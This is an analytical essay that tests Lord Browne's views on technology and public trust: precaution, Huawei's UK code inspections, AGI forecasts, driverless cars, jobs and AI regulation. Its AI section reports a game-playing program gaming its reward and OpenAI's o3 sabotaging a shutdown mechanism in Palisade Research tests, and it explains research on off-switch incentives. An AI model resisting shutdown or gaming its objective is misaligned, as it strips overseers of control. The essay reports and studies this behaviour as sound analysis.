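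But if the machines already existed, the obstacle was not a lack of engineering. A carbon tax needs voters who believe that they will get the money back and that the oil companies will have to pay, so even Browne's most technical advice depends on the trust he says is lacking.

### The precautionary principle

Browne rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before anyone has proved the harm. He attacks the strong version, which bans an invention until its makers show that it is safe. Nobody can prove that anything is completely safe, so this rule, taken literally, would forbid almost everything.

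The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Restrictions create risks too, so the strong rule would forbid them as well. A country that refuses nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn coal instead, and the smoke may kill more people.

Some campaigners come close to the version Browne attacks. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Governments have mostly agreed to something weaker. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they accepted that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but a government can still decide that a measure costs too much. Under the European Commission's guidance of 2000, officials should keep restrictions proportionate, weigh the costs and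 benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the restrictions when better evidence arrives.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defended a narrower rule, which tells people to choose the option with the least bad worst case. He would apply it only under certain conditions:

- people have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities;
- the other options could realistically end in disaster;
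- people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk.

A new phone would not meet these conditions, but a large change to the climate might.

The MMR vaccine shows how much the choice of version matters. In 1998 nobody could prove that it never caused autism, so the strong rule would have required suspending it. The Commission's rule would have required officials to also count the children who would catch measles without the vaccine.

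Browne argued in 1997 for acting on the climate without waiting for proof, a position very close to the Rio version of the precautionary principle. So he seems to accept the weak form of precaution while rejecting the name, and to disagree with many of its defenders over how much evidence of harm is enough.

In *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), researchers for the European Environment Agency examined 88 cases of precaution that people had described as false alarms and found that only four clearly were. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. The count leaves out inventions that regulation delayed, or that nobody tried to develop because approval looked hopeless. Browne worries about these losses, which are almost impossible to measure.

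### The deficit model

The "deficit model" is sociologists' critical name for the belief that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it, and that more information will win them over. The evidence mostly supports this criticism.

Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science tended to view it more favourably, but the link was weak and varied from one technology to another. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested about 1,500 Americans and found that those who were best at science and arithmetic were the most divided over climate change, along the same cultural lines as everyone else. They were not the most worried about it.

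In an experiment with 1,759 American parents, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) tried to correct the myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Parents who read the correction became less likely to believe the myth, but those who had disliked vaccines most at the start also became less likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. Later studies have rarely found that corrections backfire like this, though they often fail to change what people do.

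Sometimes the experts are the ones who lack knowledge. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep there. Officials said the restrictions would last three weeks, but the last ones ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) found that the scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, whereas the hills were acidic peat, which kept passing it to the grass. Farmers who knew the land had also seen the scientists get other things wrong, such as how sheep graze.

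In his 2014 Stanford remarks, Browne spoke of the need to "win both the rational and emotional arguments" for cleaner energy (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2014), which implies that he had already decided who was right. Publishers Weekly's *Make, Think, Imagine* (2019) quotes similar passages from the book. Browne judges fracking to be safe "when performed carefully" but admits that "rational explanations and statistics are not enough" to settle the matter, and he wants engineers to answer opponents of vaccination "sympathetically". This approach is kinder than the deficit model and recognises that facts may not persuade people, but Browne still treats critics as people to be calmed down.

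The reviewer was unimpressed for the opposite reason, calling such passages "sops to alarmism". He or she also predicted that both enthusiasts and sceptics would wish Browne had gone deeper into the controversies.

Engineers who test a criticism must also accept that it may be right. Browne told the *Guardian* that some inventions are not good for people until someone has confined them in the right way, and in the Australian article he asked engineers for humility. He seems to think that critics who worry about privacy, weapons or climate change may well be right, while those who worry about vaccines, nuclear power or fracking need the technology explained to them. Overwhelming evidence supports him on vaccines, but he had been chairman of the fracking company, so critics would want someone else to judge which concerns are valid.

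### Huawei

Browne became the first independent chairman of Huawei's British subsidiary in 2015. In City A.M.'s *Former BP boss Lord Browne to chair Huawei UK*, the parent company's chief executive, Ken Hu, presented the new board as a sign of "commitment to openness and transparency". Jerry Wang, who ran the subsidiary under Browne, wrote in *Ignore the relentless innuendo* (2019) that openness and honesty were "the only sure way to win trust". Browne told Marsh (2020), in *Engineering the future*, that he believed in trusting a company as long as one can verify what it does, a principle he credited to Ronald Reagan. He added that the British government had been verifying Huawei for a long time.

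In 2010 Huawei and the British government set up an inspection centre in Banbury, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. Huawei owned it, but its staff of about forty held high-level security clearance, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed their work. From 2014 an oversight board reported on the results every year, with the head of the NCSC as chairman and a Huawei executive as deputy. The arrangement gave outsiders far more access than BP's panel had at Tangguh. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain might have scrutinised Huawei more closely than any other supplier.

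Engineers write source code, and a build process turns it into the program that runs in the network. If inspectors approve the source code, they also have to show that the program came from it, which specialists call binary equivalence. By the end of 2019 the inspectors had done this for eight product builds. Huawei had supplied five versions of one 5G base station to Britain's four operators, so the inspectors had to analyse each version separately.

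The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident the longer it looked. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), it was satisfied that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could give "only limited assurance", and in the following report it found "no material progress" on the faults.

By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the NCSC was describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Inspectors had found critical weaknesses in broadband equipment, and British operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the weaknesses but introduced another major fault in the process. It had promised to spend $2 billion on better software, yet the board saw nothing to make it confident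 that the plan would work. All the board's members, including Huawei's own executive, agreed the report. In 2021, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*, the board noted considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Wang cited a similar finding from an earlier report as reassurance, but it concerned the faults that inspectors had found, not what Huawei might do later. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and inspecting Huawei's current code cannot reveal what Beijing might order the company to do in future.

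The defects did not lead directly to the ban either. In January 2020, after the critical reports had been published, the government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the outer part of the 5G network but kept it out of the sensitive core. In May the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that the sanctions would stop Huawei from sending affected equipment and designs to the Banbury inspectors. It also expected Huawei to redesign its products in a hurry with untested tools, and warned that gaining confidence in them "may be impossible".

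On 14 July, ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*). Meyer (2020) reported in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* that the decision would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to $2.5 billion. He also reported that Browne would leave in September, six months early.

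Politics also mattered. Segal, in *United Kingdom Bans Huawei 5G Networks*, placed the decision in the context of American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. A year earlier, parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had called the matter "a geostrategic decision" and said that perception mattered as much as anything, since Britain's closest allies had to be able to trust Britain. A trade-press article, *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, described the official reasoning as plausible but said it implied that the earlier policy had "flimsy foundations".

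Browne had blamed geopolitics before the ban. He told Marsh that he had never seen a company become "a football between two great powers" in this way, and that people considered Huawei risky because of where it came from. He was largely right about why Huawei lost, but the board's reports show that the company had also failed the part of the test it controlled.

The board rightly regarded the discovery of so many faults as proof that inspection was working. Huawei's experience is less encouraging for a company deciding whether to copy it. Every year, a public official report described Huawei's bad code, while no British board published anything similar about its competitors. When BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, needed to replace Huawei's equipment, it gave the work to Nokia and Ericsson.

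## Automation and AI: Browne's advice from 2019 set against events up to 2026

In December 2019, while still chairing Huawei's British arm, Browne wrote about the fear of artificial intelligence in *Don't Panic about AI*, an essay for Scientific American. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. The systems of 2019 could outperform people only at the tasks their makers had designed them for. Browne called the promise and peril of AGI "immense", but he doubted that anyone would build it soon, "if ever", and thought much of the alarm depended on someone doing so.

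He relied partly on what experts had told him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that researchers were still several breakthroughs away. Tong Zhang, who had run AI research at the Chinese company Tencent, saw many obstacles. Browne added the philosophical argument that engineers do not know what they would be copying, because nobody has defined intelligence and people have several kinds of it, including emotional and musical intelligence. Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber, told him that general intelligence probably does not exist, in which case, Browne wrote, there is no hope of building it.

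Browne wanted engineers to build machines that think in ways people cannot, for instance by weighing millions of variables at once, and to keep them controllable and responsive to human needs. He thought society should respond to the risks with "constructive action and regulation", and without alarmism.

### The forecast

The philosophical argument is weak because engineers can build things that nobody can yet define or explain. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines. Similarly, developers trained language models to predict text, and the models picked up abilities that nobody had defined beforehand. A machine with enough separate abilities could do most people's work even if Ghahramani is right that no single quantity called general intelligence exists.

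The experts were a better guide, and in 2019 most of their colleagues would have agreed that AGI was a long way off. Katja Grace and colleagues (2018) had surveyed 352 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The phrase "if ever" implied more doubt than that forecast did.

Russell was also more worried than Browne's quotation suggests. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalled that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Russell concluded that the need for a further breakthrough is little reassurance, because nobody knows when it will come. Browne used the same period of physics to argue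 that repeated warnings about nuclear war would have deprived the world of many discoveries.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR put the horizon of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, at about two seconds. In a report of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, it found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon has grown nearly 50,000 times since the year of Browne's essay, though this ratio is rough because METR has changed its tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time needs somebody to check its work.

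The models have also become less specialised. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Whether this is AGI is still open to argument, but anyone who had planned around "if ever" would have been badly prepared for 2026.

### The danger of a fixed goal

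Even if Browne was wrong about when AGI would arrive, he could still have been right about its danger. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the gravest risk from AGI is that it would pursue a set objective at the expense of everything else. He quoted Russell's version, the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and regretted it.

He then wrote that if "generalized human-like intelligence is impossible, many concerns about AI evaporate". This does not follow for the concern he had just called the gravest. A machine is dangerous in the way Bostrom describes if somebody has given it a goal that leaves out things people care about, it is capable enough to pursue that goal effectively, and it keeps going when people object. It doesn't have to be human-like. The fears that do depend on a human-like machine are of aggression and revenge,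 as in the *Terminator* films, and Browne had already set those aside as unlikely.

The problem occurs even in very simple systems. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets. It repeatedly crashed and caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Browne had seen something similar among BP's managers, who pursued low injury rates and lower costs while the risk of an explosion at Texas City grew.

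More capable systems have since resisted being switched off. In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow it, and in 7 of 100 even when it was. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks. If so, this was a fixed-goal problem that involved no human motive.

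Browne did take an interest in a remedy. He praised Russell's work on machines that are uncertain about their own objectives, because such a machine is willing to let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2017) set out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*. Let *U* be the value to a person of some plan, which the machine can only estimate. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. If the person knows what they want and stops only bad plans, the expected values are:

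- act at once: E[*U*]
- switch off: 0
- let the person decide: E[max(*U*, 0)]

Letting the person decide is never worse than the other two options. Suppose the machine assigns an 80 per cent probability to the plan being worth +10 and a 20 per cent probability to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 8, because the person will block the bad outcome. But if the machine assigns a 100 per cent probability to the plan being worth +10, both choices are worth 10, and leaving the switch alone has no advantage.

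The result depends on the person's judgement. If people wrongly stopped 60 per cent of the good plans, deferring would be worth only 3.2, and the machine would do better to ignore them. Ryan Carey (2018) also pointed out that a machine that starts with mistaken assumptions about what people might want can come to assign high probability to the wrong goal and resist correction. Browne picked a serious line of research, but in 2019 it was still far from giving engineers a machine they could control.

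He also saw no need to write a "rigidly defined moral code" into AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents describing the values they want their models to have. These documents are hardly rigid, since they leave much to the models' judgement, but the companies evidently thought the concern remained.

### Driverless cars

Automation on the roads offers a more measurable test of Browne's worry that fear will block a useful technology. He cites the view of Amnon Shashua, who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, that the public will accept driverless systems only if they are a thousand times safer than people. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars did all the driving and deaths fell in proportion, the yearly toll would be:

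| Who is driving | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| People | 39,000 |
| Cars ten times safer | 3,900 |
| Cars a thousand times safer | 39 |

Once a car that is ten times safer is ready, each year spent waiting for one that is a thousand times safer would therefore lead to about 35,100 avoidable deaths. When the safer car arrived, it would save about 3,860 more lives a year than the first. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation reached a similar conclusion in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), using more realistic assumptions about how quickly people replace their cars.

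Waymo, Google's sister company, has reported roughly a tenfold reduction in serious injuries. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo's own staff make the comparison, but American companies have to report such crashes to the federal regulator, so outsiders can check much of it. The distance is too short to show much about deaths alone, since American drivers would on average have caused only one or two over that many miles.

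For the same reason, nobody could show that a car met Shashua's standard before putting it on public roads, so a public that insisted on this proof would never get the cars. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate a thousand times lower, a company would need to drive about 250 billion miles without a death, which is about as far as the whole country drives in a month.

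In practice people have not insisted. Only 13 per cent of American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA in early 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, yet by that spring Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. What people tell pollsters may differ from what they do, as with O'Neill's patients who distrusted drug companies. But unlike passengers, pedestrians who cross in front of these cars have not chosen to use them.

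In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the state's regulator said the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed, among other things, an "us versus them" mentality towards regulators. Browne described BP's mistake in Colombia in almost the same way. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

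The Cruise case supports Browne's advice on openness better than most of his own examples do. It gives less support to his theory that anger at one product spreads to technology in general, because Waymo kept its permits and expanded in the same city.

The same arithmetic can include the risk of a backlash. If the thousandfold car is ten years away, launching the tenfold car now would save 351,000 lives in the meantime. If the launch instead provoked a twenty-year ban on all driverless cars, the ban would keep the thousandfold car off the roads for its first ten years, when it would have saved about 390,000 lives. Launching now still saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a ban is above about 47 per cent. Browne is right that engineers should include public trust in their calculations, but the fear of losing it would rarely justify a ten-year wait.

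### Jobs

In 2019 Browne expected machines to work with people. He wrote in his AI essay that people would become "smarter and more capable" as computers did, and told The Guardian that "machines without humans will go nowhere". Both remarks leave out people whose work a machine can do alone, though neither is a forecast of employment.

There has been no mass unemployment so far. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported by Fortune. The bank also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend.

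The evidence on office work is less reassuring. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attributed the gap to people not being hired in the first place, and named AI as a possible cause. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford had used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Neither finding proves that AI was responsible. Companies had hired heavily after the pandemic, interest rates then rose, and white-collar jobs began to decline when AI models could do much less than they can now.

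If AI is the reason some graduate jobs were never created, radical engagement does not easily reach the graduates who would have filled them. BP could identify the villagers around Bintuni Bay, but these graduates are not workers, neighbours or customers of any particular company, so no company has an obvious reason to talk to them.

### Whether openness earns trust

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Two thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, and 70 per cent thought it needed regulation. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, trust had fallen from 63 to 56 per cent.

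This is hard to blame on ignorance. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to benefit the country over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public. But similar shares of both groups, 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public, worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating it. Teaching the public what experts know might make people more hopeful about AI without making them want less regulation.

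Browne's remedy of openness has a mixed record in experiments. In thirteen experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI for a task than in those who did not. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for marking by about 16 per cent, and investors' trust in a fund that used it by about 18 per cent. Neither softer wording nor compulsory disclosure removed the effect. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so disclosure may still be safer for anyone likely to be found out.

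These experiments bear only slightly on what Browne recommends. Students cannot judge whether their marks are right just from knowing that AI did the marking, whereas people can use a company's published crash records to judge its safety. A study by René Kizilcec (2016) of 103 online students whose grades an algorithm had adjusted is more relevant. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system more if they were given an explanation of the procedure, but this gain disappeared if they were also shown the raw marks and calculations.

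More openness can make people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were less likely to notice when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. For AI, then, Browne's advice to publish needs to be combined with the point he added after his climate speech, that someone competent has to audit the results.

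His advice to involve people early has more support from those who build useful tools. In *Why do so many AI tools end up in the AI graveyard*, Webb (2026), an Oxford professor of international law, argues that many AI tools never get past a pilot and that involving communities from the outset could be the key to making them work. Early involvement is sensible for a tool that a court or a clinic can decline to use, but it offers less protection against a system whose failure would hurt people who never had contact with it.

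### Regulation, and Browne's own position

Browne asked for regulation instead of alarm, but in Britain alarm has come before regulation. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Holmes called for a bill covering AI in every sector "now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The following month, ministers set up an AI Taskforce to speed up the use of AI in public services. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the minister for AI called the technology "likely the most significant technology in human history".

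On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He proposed international principles that would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks, and indicated that these should come before any dedicated British law. Browne had asked for much the same things. But he had cited the self-improving machine, an idea the mathematician Irving Good put forward in 1965, as an example of people imagining more than was probable, while Burnham treated the possibility as a reason to regulate.

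Browne's public remarks on AI have become more commercial. In *The U.K. mustn’t forget its engineering strengths*, Browne (2023) sounded protective of his profession, complaining that society was "increasingly distracted" by impressive innovations such as AI. By December 2025, in Cleaning Up's *Honey, I Shrunk the Oil And Gas Sector* (2025), he was excited about using AI to discover enzymes that could turn wood or waste into clean fuel. Researchers once had to find such enzymes one by one. He also described a company in his fund's portfolio that predicts where power lines might start wildfires, so that utilities can switch them off.

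When asked whether the AI boom was a bubble, Browne replied, "We'll know when it bursts." He did not discuss AI's dangers or its regulation, but he repeated his older advice that communities near energy projects should be able to believe "something good is happening to them" and should not be "berated like school children". The notes to Aurora Energy Research's *Lord Browne on the New Energy Equation* (2026), a podcast recorded that spring, describe similar hopes for electricity grids and new materials.

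Browne has a financial interest in these hopes being fulfilled. SparkCognition (2022), an American company that sells AI to industry and is now called Avathon, announced him as chairman of its board in February 2022. He had joined the board in 2020, after the essay, so this role cannot explain his scepticism about AGI. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* also lists him as holding shares in Avathon and in Voyager Labs, which applies AI to the study of human behaviour. Meta sued Voyager Labs in 2023, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from about 600,000 Facebook users. When the Guardian asked Browne in 2019 about surveillance and the loss of privacy, he called them "worrying".

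The register belongs to the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and which Browne co-chairs with the government's chief scientific adviser. That role gives him a better chance than most people to press for the openness and regulation he recommends. The council's main advice on AI has been about industrial growth. Its *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) urged the government to help companies launch 50 new AI chips in five years. Britain would need about 5,000 chip designers to do this, on top of the roughly 7,000 that its existing industry already needed. Nick McKeown, a computer scientist, led the work on the advice.

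The Council for Science and Technology's *Meeting minutes, December 2025* (2026) record that Browne chaired a meeting where members discussed possible British specialities, including "physical AI", which runs robots and machinery. Avathon's business is close to this, though the company is American and might gain nothing from a British programme. Browne had declared the interest, as the rules require. His critics in Lancashire would still recognise the arrangement, because he was advising the government on a technology while chairing a company that sold it.
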